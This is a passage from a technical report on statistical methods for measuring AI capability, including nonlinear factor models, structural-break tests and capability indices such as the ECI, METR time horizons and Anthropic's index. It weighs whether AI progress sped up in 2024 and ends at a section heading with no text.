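x_i is the list of standardised values in row i, ‖x_i − x_j‖² is the sum of squared differences between the two rows, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a table with T rows, the algorithm is:

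1. Compute the kernel for every pair of rows, which gives a T-by-T grid K.
2. Centre the grid: K_c = K − JK − KJ + JKJ, where every entry of the T-by-T grid J is 1/T.
3. Find the eigenvectors a of K_c with the largest eigenvalues, from K_c a = μa.
4. Multiply K_c by each eigenvector. The result, K_c a, gives one factor value for each row.

Kernel PCA estimates one weight per row, whereas linear PCA estimates one per series. The result is the same as running PCA on a very large set of nonlinear functions of the series, without having to compute those functions. A kernel factor can therefore rise slowly over one range and steeply over another, or separate a cluster of unusual rows from the rest. As the kernel parameter γ approaches zero, the factors approach those from linear PCA, apart from their scale.

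Kutateladze (2021), in *The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling*, tested the method on 128 monthly US series. He forecast eight of them one month to two years ahead, for the period from 1970 to April 2020. Each forecast used at most the previous ten years of data. The table shows the method's mean squared errors for five of the eight series at the 12-month horizon, divided by those of linear PCA factors, so values below 1 are an improvement.

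| Method | Personal income | Employment | Consumer prices | Federal funds rate | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on the series and their squares | 1.38 | 1.92 | 1.32 | 2.42 | 2.09 |
| Linear factors plus their squares | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| Quadratic kernel | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 2.04 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

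The sigmoid kernel, tanh(γx_i′x_j + 1), performed best for all five. Across all eight targets, it reduced squared error by an average of 9% at 12 months and 10% at 24 months, but by less than 1% at one month. Kutateladze notes that linear models are known to be hard to beat at short horizons.

The methods based on squares did much worse than linear PCA. At 24 months, adding squared factors to the forecasting equation multiplied the squared error by at least 19 for every target, and by 386 for employment. A few very bad forecasts could produce these ratios, because squaring exaggerates any extreme factor value. The sigmoid and Gaussian kernels are bounded, so an extreme month has limited influence. Some of their advantage may come from this robustness rather than from curved relationships in the economy.

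Hauzenberger and colleagues found more support for squares. They forecast monthly US inflation using only the data available at the time, and squared components were among the best methods for predicting one quarter ahead. One likely reason for the difference is that they shrank the regression coefficients towards zero, while Kutateladze used ordinary least squares.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row of the table into a few numbers, the factors, and then reconstructs the row from them. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction error. *Reduced Order Modeling for Parameterized Time-Dependent PDEs* (2020) notes that an autoencoder with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions is equivalent to PCA. With more layers and nonlinear functions, an autoencoder can approximate almost any relationship between factors and series, including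 a sudden change in how the series move together.

Hauzenberger and colleagues found that an autoencoder forecast inflation one month ahead better than linear PCA and the other nonlinear methods did. Nonlinear methods helped most during recessions and the COVID-19 pandemic. No method was best throughout, but an average that gave more weight to recently successful models forecast almost as well as the best single model. Such an average is useful because forecasters don't know in advance which method will be most accurate.

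Klieber (2023), in *Non-linear dimension reduction in factor-augmented vector autoregressions*, compared linear factors with nonlinear ones from an autoencoder to estimate how the US economy responds to an unexpected interest rate cut. A factor-augmented vector autoregression predicts several series and factors from the past values of all of them. Both kinds of factors gave similar estimates on data up to 2019. When Klieber added the pandemic months, the linear model's estimates became very uncertain and sometimes ambiguous, while the nonlinear model's estimates stayed precise and consistent with economic theory. The nonlinear estimates were more stable, but they may not have been more accurate, because nobody knows the true responses.

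*Time-varying Factor Augmented Vector Autoregression with Grouped Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found that a nonlinear autoencoder began to forecast unemployment and the price level better than a linear one around the 2008 financial crisis. The advantage shrank once the forecasting coefficients could change over time, which suggests that nonlinearity and changing coefficients partly substitute for each other. After the pandemic began, both autoencoders' unemployment forecasts got worse relative to PCA, though the nonlinear one's worsened less.

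### Trees that correct a linear model

Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, keep a full linear model and add a nonlinear correction:

y_t = Ax_t + Λμ(x_t) + ε_t

y_t is the list of series in quarter t, x_t contains their values in earlier quarters, and A holds the linear coefficients. μ(x_t) is a short list of nonlinear functions that all the series share, and the loadings Λ determine how much each one affects each series.

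Each function is the sum of 250 small regression trees. A regression tree splits the data into groups at thresholds, such as a credit spread of 2%, and predicts a constant within each group. The sum can therefore represent an abrupt change as well as a smooth curve. The estimation shrinks Λ towards zero, so the model becomes nearly linear when the relationships in the data are linear.

Clark and colleagues forecast 22 quarterly US series from 2002 to 2023. They compared the methods by energy score, which measures how far a forecast distribution for all the series was from what happened. The table shows the scores of the version with eight nonlinear functions divided by those of the linear model.

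| Horizon | 2002–2023 | 2002–2007 | 2008–2019 | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 4 quarters | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 8 quarters | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 12 quarters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The gains were largest from 2008 to 2019. From 2020 the results were mixed, and the linear model was 6% better at forecasting one quarter ahead, although that period has only 16 quarters.

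The nonlinear correction was small. Its standard deviation was less than a tenth of the linear part's for GDP, unemployment and the federal funds rate, but more than four tenths for consumer prices. For measures of real activity, the correction was close to zero in normal times and spiked in 2008–09 and 2020. A model that let every coefficient drift over time scored 15% worse than the linear model at four quarters and 38% worse at eight. Limited flexibility shared by many series seems to work better than letting every coefficient vary.

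### Regime-switching models

A regime-switching model replaces one set of coefficients with two or more. In a threshold model, an observed variable determines which set applies. Clark and colleagues simulated data from a threshold model in which the factors followed one set of coefficients when a recent average of the first series was negative and another when it was positive. Their tree model forecast these data much better than the linear model, even though it was given no information about the threshold.

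In a Markov-switching model, the regime is unobserved, and the analyst infers it from the data. A simple version with one factor is:

x_jt = λ_j f_t + e_jt

f_t = f_{t−1} + g(s_t) + u_t

P(s_t = k | s_{t−1} = i) = p_ik

s_t is the regime in period t, g(s_t) is the factor's average growth in that regime, and p_ik is the probability of moving from regime i to regime k. e_jt and u_t are random noise. The analyst estimates the loadings, the growth rates, the size of the noise and the switching probabilities, as well as the probability of each regime in each period. This version represents a trend break. Letting the loadings depend on s_t would represent a loading break, and a regime that lasts for one period would represent a level shift.

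Suppose an index grows by an average of 6 points a year in a slow regime and 14 in a fast one, with a standard deviation of 4 points in both, and has a 10% chance each year of switching regimes. If the index was known to be in the slow regime last year and gains 14 points this year, the probability that it is now in the fast regime rises to 45%. A second 14-point gain the next year raises it to 86%.

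Suppose instead that the index gains 30 points in the first year. This is far outside both regimes but closer to the fast one, so the model assigns the fast regime a probability above 99.9% and forecasts a gain of about 13 points for the following year. The model can't forecast a third, much faster regime unless the analyst adds one, and the analyst would have no earlier data for estimating its growth rate or duration.

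Switching probabilities are just as hard to estimate. If capability growth has switched once in the available history, a simple Poisson model gives a 95% interval of 0.03 to 5.6 for the average number of switches in a period of that length, so switches could be very rare or very common. Economists can estimate switching probabilities more precisely because they have data on many recessions.

### Why these gains may not carry over to AI

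The small number of rows is less of an obstacle than it seems. Kutateladze fitted kernel methods to fewer than 120 months of data for each forecast, about as many rows as Zhu's 96 model configurations. But each month had values for more than 100 series, with no systematic gaps, whereas Zhu had 12 benchmarks and had already excluded most configurations because they had missing scores. Tree-based methods did worse than linear ones on Zhu's 96 configurations.

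Autoencoders need even more data. Klieber's network had three layers, with 126, 86 and 46 neurons, before its five factors. The connections among those layers and the factors alone have about 15,000 weights, while Zhu's table has 1,152 scores. Even a much smaller network for 12 benchmarks, with six neurons on each side of a single factor, would have 181 parameters, compared with 12 loadings in the linear one-factor model.

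The bigger problem is that a new frontier model, unlike most new months of economic data, often lies outside the range of past data. Nonlinear methods that fit the past data equally well can behave very differently outside that range.

A Gaussian kernel can give a model far above the rest a factor value close to the average model's. Suppose five models score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a single standardised measure, and γ is 0.5. The first kernel factor is 0 for the average model, 0.72 for the model at 1 and 0.81 for the model at 2. A new model at 3 would get a factor value of 0.38, and one at 4, twice as far above the average as the previous best, would get only 0.08. The value falls because the kernel assigns a distant model near-zero similarity to every model in the data. With a smaller γ, the drop starts at a higher score, but the method becomes more like linear PCA.

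Other methods fail in different ways. The sigmoid kernel levels off, so it shrinks a large jump. Regression trees predict a constant beyond their last threshold. Clark and colleagues' combination is safer than trees alone because its linear part keeps rising. A quadratic curve can turn downwards. For example, if models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 score 50%, 80% and 90%, a quadratic through those points predicts 80% at a capability of 3.

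### How a curve can absorb a jump

A flexible curve can also hide a jump that has already happened. Suppose four successive models score 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on every benchmark, and a fifth scores 70%. A straight line between capability and score fits these results perfectly, and implies that the fifth model's gain in capability was three times the earlier gains. A flexible curve fits them just as well with a gain of the usual size, if every benchmark's curve is three times as steep above 40%.

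This works for any set of scores, for the same reason that distances on the ECI depend on its assumed curve. If the curves can take any rising shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and the size of a jump has no meaning.

If the sixth model gains as much capability as the first few did, the straight line predicts a score of 80% and the steeper curve predicts 100%. The analyst can't choose between the line and the curve by comparing how well they fit the existing scores.

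Restricting the shape of the curve helps measure the size of a jump. The ECI's logistic curves, for example, can fit a simultaneous leap on easy and hard benchmarks only if most of it comes from a rise in capability. An outside scale, such as how long tasks take people, can also help. Either way, the measured size of a jump depends on an assumption from outside the table of scores.

### Item response models with several skills

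Curves on a single scale still can't describe a jump that affects only some skills. A multi-dimensional item response model gives each AI model several abilities and lets each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. In its usual form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

g_b + (1 − g_b) σ(Σ_k a_bk θ_mk − d_b)

θ_mk is the model's ability in skill k, a_bk is the benchmark's loading on that skill, and d_b sets its difficulty. g_b is the score from random guessing. If a new training method improves only mathematics, the model can record a rise in that ability and none in the others.

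This form is called compensatory because strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 1 on each of two skills, a difficulty of 4 and no guessing. A model with abilities of 2 and 2 and a model with abilities of 4 and 0 would both score 50%. Many real tasks need both skills. A non-compensatory form multiplies together separate curves for each skill. If each curve has a difficulty of 2, the first model scores 25% and the second about 10%.

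Extra dimensions bring back the rotation problem from factor analysis. They also leave less data for each estimate. A fit with four skills requires four ability estimates for each model, and a typical model may have scores on only a handful of benchmarks.

### A four-axis version of the ECI

In August 2026, researchers extended the Bayesian version of the ECI to four skills so they could place people on the same scales as AI models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single index cannot rank people above these models on ARC-AGI and also below them on GPQA.

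They added nine human groups to the data, from average people to committees of experts, and named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
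| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has tested them |

The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version did. Much of that advantage may come from including people, whose profile differs so much from that of AI models. A comparison restricted to AI models would show more clearly how many dimensions it takes to describe them.

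Only 6% of the cells in the table have scores, and the average test-taker has about six. When the researchers fitted the model without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. They therefore required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis. They also assumed that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the previous one, by an amount that grows with the time between them. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes.

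However, four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those six, AI models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence and would reach expert level by spring 2027. In the other four, the models were still behind the average person. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the data which is right.

The second assumption makes jumps especially hard to measure. When a new model has few scores on an axis, its estimated ability depends heavily on the steady improvement that the researchers assumed. The estimate will then be too low after a real jump and too high after a disappointing release. For example, the benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy axis have no scores from models released after mid-2024, so later models' positions on that axis come almost entirely from the assumption. The researchers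 sensibly left this axis out of their forecasts.

### ADeLe and its 18 fixed dimensions

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) uses 18 dimensions chosen in advance, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of several fields, rather than extracting dimensions from scores. Lexin Zhou and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. A written rubric defines levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. For most of the knowledge dimensions, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

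A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. An AI model's ability on a dimension is roughly the rating at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions rated no higher on any other dimension.

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works badly for AI because the population of models keeps changing. An ability that every current model has, or that every one lacks, produces no differences between scores and therefore no factor. This is a strong argument for fixing dimensions in advance, because otherwise, when some models gain a new ability, it might first appear as a change in the number of factors.

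A factor model with one dominant factor still has residuals, which can be large for particular benchmarks. Another of the team's arguments, that AI models can't be uneven in what they can do if they have only one to three underlying capabilities, is therefore weaker.

The team tested the 18 dimensions by using them to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. The average AUC was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks the predictor had not been trained on. The small drop is the most impressive part of the result, because a capability measure is meant to predict performance on new tasks. The single general factor in *AI Cartography* had a higher AUC of 0.90, but it predicted held-out answers within a fixed set of benchmarks, which is an easier problem.

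ADeLe also has an advantage for tracking jumps because adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones, as it can with the ECI. Each model's scores depend only on its own answers and the question ratings. But the scale could shift if the ratings do, for example if a different language model rates new questions. ADeLe also requires results for individual questions, which many evaluators don't publish.

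ADeLe's method of computing abilities can attribute a jump to the wrong dimension. Suppose a question demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, and a model has true abilities of 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because its natural science ability is too low, but ADeLe counts the failure against its formal science ability, since that demand is higher. If the next version improves only in natural sciences, it will start to answer such questions correctly, and its measured ability in formal sciences will rise.

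The first version of ADeLe has only text questions and no tasks that require tools, so it would miss a jump in a model's ability to work as an agent. None of its questions is rated above level 5, and on every group of dimensions at least one model already scores higher than that. Scores above 5 are extrapolated from how reliably a model answers easier questions, so they are least certain for the strongest models.

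## Testing whether progress on an index has sped up

Once an organisation has chosen how to score models, it can plot the best score so far against time and look for a bend. With noisy scores from a few dozen releases, nearly every such plot seems to bend somewhere, so the organisation needs to know how large a bend chance alone would produce.

### Fitting a broken line

Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break date estimation for models with deterministic structural change*, write a broken line as

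y_t = a + bt + c·DU_t + d·DT_t + u_t

DU_t is 0 up to the break and 1 afterwards, so its coefficient c is the level shift. DT_t is 0 up to the break and then equals the time since the break, so its coefficient d is the change in the growth rate. The term u_t is the deviation from the line.

Suppose an index grows by 6 points a year. If it jumps once by 8 points and keeps growing at the same rate (a level shift), it gains 14 points in the first year. It gains the same amount if its growth rate rises to 14 points a year (a trend break). After three years, the level shift has produced a gain of 26 points and the trend break a gain of 42, so two changes that look the same after one year lead to very different forecasts.

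If the analyst leaves out either the jump term or the slope-change term, the other absorbs part of its effect. Suppose the index jumps by 4 points in September and its growth rises from 6 to 14 points a year. The new trend line, extended backwards, meets the old one six months earlier, in March. A fitted line that can bend but not jump will therefore tend to bend before September.

To date a break, the analyst fits the equation once for every candidate date and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. This works well if deviations from the line fade quickly. If they persist, as in a random walk, fitting the changes from one period to the next works better. A level shift then appears as a single unusual change, and a trend break as a lasting rise in the average change. Harvey and Leybourne show that each method can fail badly on the other kind of data, and suggest trying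 several versions of the fit and keeping the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Deviations at the AI frontier probably persist, because a developer who finds an unexpected improvement also uses it in later models.

### Why searching for the date matters

The Chow test requires the analyst to choose the break date in advance, such as the date the first reasoning model was released. It compares the fit of a single line with that of two separate lines, one before the date and one after. If there is no break, the test statistic follows a known distribution. That distribution no longer applies if the analyst tries every date and reports the largest statistic, because the largest of many random values is bigger than a typical one.

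If the break date is chosen by searching the middle 70% of a long sample, a nominal 5% test for a change in an average gives a false alarm about 40% of the time. Picking the date by looking at the chart has a similar effect. Ball warns in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?* that a test at a date chosen from the data can indicate a break where none exists.

In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the largest statistic when nothing has changed. For one coefficient, the 1% threshold rises from 6.6 for a date fixed in advance to 12.2 for the largest statistic. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) applies the method to a seven-coefficient equation for US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic is 27, which would give a p-value of about 0.0003 if the date had been fixed in advance. Andrews's correction raises the p-value to 0.008.

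Even Andrews's thresholds are too lenient in a small sample, so Hansen uses a bootstrap. It generates many artificial datasets without a break, repeats the whole search on each, and counts how often the largest statistic reaches 27. The p-value rises to 0.106, so a break that seemed almost certain is no longer significant. A bootstrap is especially advisable for an AI index because Andrews's thresholds assume predictors that fluctuate around a stable average, whereas the predictor here is time, which keeps increasing.

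The date is often uncertain too. The best estimate in the GDP example is the end of 1980. One method gives a 90% interval of three years around it, and a more cautious method gives an interval of thirty years.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. The analyst first tests no breaks against one or more, then one against two, and so on until a test is not significant. Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% threshold for each test when allowing up to five breaks, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%. They also describe an information criterion that penalizes each break date three times as much as an ordinary coefficient, to account for the search over possible dates.

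In 2003, Andrews proposed a separate test for the newest observations, which the search usually excludes. It compares the residuals in the last few periods with those in every earlier run of the same length. An analyst testing the last three of 20 releases has only 15 earlier runs for comparison. The newest run would be the most extreme by luck about one time in 16, so even that result is not quite significant at the 5% level.

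A random walk with constant average growth can also stay above or below its trend for years, and those stretches look like changes in speed. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends among the field's three major innovations. These tests need longer records than AI indices have so far.

### How quickly a doubling would show up

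Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how soon they could detect an acceleration with their capability scale. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years, and capability rises steadily until 2027, then speeds up. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rises steadily throughout. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. The researchers estimated capabilities from these scores, fitted a line with one break to the estimates for frontier models, and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it. They counted a ratio above a set threshold as a detection.

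With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. A fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

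The method also detected accelerations that had not happened. In simulations with steady progress, the false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and suppose the method always detects a real doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, a detection raises that probability to only 40%. It would rise to 64% with a false-alarm rate of 14%, and to 32% with a rate of 54%.

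We should expect some false alarms, because the slope ratio ignores uncertainty in the slopes. Two slopes estimated from a handful of models can easily differ by a factor of two by chance. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations. Real data may produce more false alarms than the simulations did, because the simulated deviations were independent across models, so a lucky advance in one model did not improve later ones.

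On real data, the method put a break in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. If the true ratio is exactly 2, random error will put the estimate below 2 about half the time, so this threshold makes it easy to miss a real doubling.

The estimated date of the speed-up is five months before the first reasoning model came out, which makes it harder to credit reasoning models. They could still be the cause if they brought both a jump and faster growth, because a fitted line that can change slope but can't jump would then place the change too early. Ho and colleagues point out that METR had found a similar change in time horizons. The doubling time of those horizons may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times.

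### Eight curves and four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how accurate their forecasts would have been, so a curve does not rank higher for fitting the noise in past data.

The study compared eight curves. One was a straight line, another was a line that may bend, and a third was a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five accelerate smoothly, from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later data, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error over the next six months.

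| Metric | Main content | Earliest forecasts used data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Benchmarks in many fields | June 2024 | Strong |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Software tasks | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined maths index | School competitions to research problems | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | None |

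On the first three metrics, the pair of separate lines gave the best forecasts. The study found that reasoning models started with a one-off jump (a level shift) and then improved two to three times as fast as the others (a trend break). The conclusion held whether the data included every record-setting model, only the main numbered releases, or daily values of the frontier. Using daily values prevents a burst of releases from counting as faster progress.

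However, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics. Epoch AI tested each ranking by dropping single observations, or blocks of them, and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. The curves that remained plausible predict very different future progress, so the study gives much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does for any particular growth rate.

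Forecast scoring also doesn't remove all hindsight. The researchers knew in 2026 that the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models mattered, but nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for models that did not exist yet. Naming the groups after seeing the results is a mild version of searching for a break date. The "reasoning" label is also imprecise because it covers two changes that the data can't separate. In the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

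### How general the speed-up is

The three metrics that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check many of the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers. The maths index and the ECI also share benchmarks, so the three metrics provide weaker evidence of acceleration than three independent ones would.

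WeirdML is an exception. Its tasks also involve writing code, but a single straight line gave the best forecasts. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, the speed-up depends on these conditions as well as on the subject. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change of slope. The result is weak evidence of steady progress and mostly shows how little data exists outside the favoured fields.

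A faster rise in the ECI doesn't mean that models are improving faster at everything, because a large speed-up in some fields can raise the index as much as a smaller one in all of them. Separate indices for writing, legal work or visual tasks would help distinguish the two cases, but they would need benchmarks that evaluators have run on models from both before and after 2024.

### The objection that capability has no unit

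Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which is that saying progress has accelerated requires an interval scale, where one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius have this property for temperature, but exam marks generally don't. Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability, including the ECI, is more like exam marks because it can rank models, but the distances between them depend on the analyst's assumptions.

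The table shows how much this matters for four models released a year apart, with scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Each of the other rows replaces these scores with different numbers but keeps the models in the same order.

| Scale | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Yearly gains | Last gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score x | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 10, 20, 40 | 4 |
| 3x | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 30, 60, 120 | 4 |
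| log₂(x/10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 100 − 1000/x | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 50, 25, 12.5 | 0.25 |

Multiplying every score by a constant changes the gains but not their ratio, and adding a constant changes neither. Anthropic describes acceleration on its own index as a ratio of two slopes, so the result doesn't depend on the index's unit or zero point. A nonlinear rescaling, however, can change the ratio to almost any value. The same four models here show acceleration, steady progress or a slowdown, depending on the scale.

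Time horizons, for example, rise exponentially when measured in minutes, but their logarithm rises in nearly a straight line, much like the ECI. Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719, so if capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. This is a strong argument against treating minutes as units of capability, but a much weaker one against using their logarithm, as Epoch AI did.

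### Whether the 2024 bend is an artefact

Lewis also suggests that changes in the tests could have caused the bend in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers released models designed for such problems. On average, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. If the newer tests favour skills the new models are strong in, the index gives those skills more weight and overstates general progress.

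METR's tasks also fall into two groups. The shortest quarter or so are mainly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. As with all-or-nothing grading, a small gain in reliability per action can greatly improve the chance of finishing a longer project. Progress on METR's tasks appears to speed up at about the point where models move from the first group to the second. Both metrics could therefore show faster progress in 2024 for the same reason, in which case their agreement would not confirm that progress had sped up.

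The mechanism is more convincing for time horizons than for the ECI. The ECI already allows for differences in discrimination, so sharper benchmarks shouldn't create a bend unless they also measure something different or have response curves of a different shape. METR's model gives each AI model one slope for all tasks. Lewis cites the strange result that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

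The maths index also accelerated, which is some evidence that a shift towards mathematics doesn't fully explain the ECI's acceleration. Lewis replies that the maths index's newer benchmarks are also more discriminating than its older one. He concedes that his analysis is far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if progress had really accelerated and the item response model had measured it correctly. Refitting the ECI with the same mix of subjects before and after 2024 would be a more direct test, although few suitable older benchmarks remain unsaturated.

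### Equal multiples of human time

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's scale using its own results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their starting point was a version of METR's model in which the probability p that AI model j completes a task of human length t is given by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β log₂ t

Here α_j is the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The revised equation replaces log₂ t with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments, that never falls as tasks get longer. All 26 models share this curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

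The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on a logarithmic axis.

To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks and predicted results for families they had left out of the fit. They tested two versions of the spline model, one of which also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Both beat the straight-line model on all twelve measures of accuracy, though many of the differences for individual AI models could not be distinguished from zero. The estimates changed most for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era.

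Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons. After they chose the best constant multiplier and offset, the abilities α_j from their second model almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). The published figures are therefore very good measures of ability on METR's tasks, though slightly wrong as measures of human time. Multiplying and shifting leaves slope ratios unchanged, so a change of speed in METR's published trend should show up in the abilities too.

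Extending the trend is riskier. METR's longest tasks take only about 30 hours, and the curve could be flat or steep beyond that. The scale also depends on which tasks are used and who does them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimated time horizons on mathematical programming problems using two curves. Both curves ranked the AI models similarly, but their time horizons agreed only to within an order of magnitude. This supports Lewis's view that the order of items on a scale is more reliable than the distances between them.

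### What a change of scale cannot remove

A forecaster can accept much of Lewis's argument and still use an index, for example to predict when a model will reach 50% on a certain benchmark. Relabelling the capability scale also relabels the benchmark's difficulty, so the same path of progress gives the same date. The scale matters only when the forecaster assumes that a straight line will continue, and they can test that assumption against past forecasts. On the current ECI, a single straight line predicted later models less accurately than separate lines did, which is meaningful even if an ECI point is not a natural unit.

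A sudden bend is also harder to attribute to the index's scale than a gradual one. A smooth rescaling can straighten a smooth curve, but removing a sharp corner takes a rescaling with its own corner at exactly the capability level that the frontier had reached on the date of the break. Lewis's seam between two sets of tests could create such a corner, which makes that argument stronger than the general point about units. With so few releases, though, analysts can't be sure that the bend was sharp.

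Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence when they don't share assumptions. The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon are both based on logistic curves, so their agreement is little evidence that the logistic shape is right. Measures with their own units, such as how much customers will pay for a better model, would be more independent. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, although prices and adoption also depend on many things besides capability.

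The best test would compare how fast two groups of models improve at the same level of capability. Suppose that reasoning models are improving by 14 points a year when they reach an ECI of 140, and non-reasoning models by 6. Any smooth rescaling multiplies both speeds by the same factor at that level, so reasoning models remain 2.3 times as fast. This test requires the slower group to reach the same levels as the faster one, and the two groups overlap little at the frontier. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025, scored 2.09, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024.

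## How developers and evaluators read capability jumps in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced Anthropic's own capability index, which had bent upward. Anthropic checks for such a bend because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. An index that hasn't bent can rule out a doubling, because AI can't be speeding up progress if progress hasn't sped up. If the index does bend, the company has to work out why.

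### The Anthropic ECI

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code and added its own test results. The April fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. All the scores go into one item response model, which puts Anthropic's and other companies' models on the same scale. Anthropic calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It warns that AECI and ECI values aren't directly comparable, since only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones.

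Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends heavily on the few hard ones. Anthropic drew error bars by refitting the index on 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the benchmarks. The bars were long for this model, but they may still be too short. If the index behaves like an average over benchmarks, the spread across these samples is only half the true standard error, because the samples share most of their benchmarks. The bars also don't cover how the score would change with a different collection of benchmarks, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

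To measure a change in speed, Anthropic uses each model's best setting and drops any model that doesn't beat the company's previous record. It then fits one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

### How one model can double or quadruple a slope

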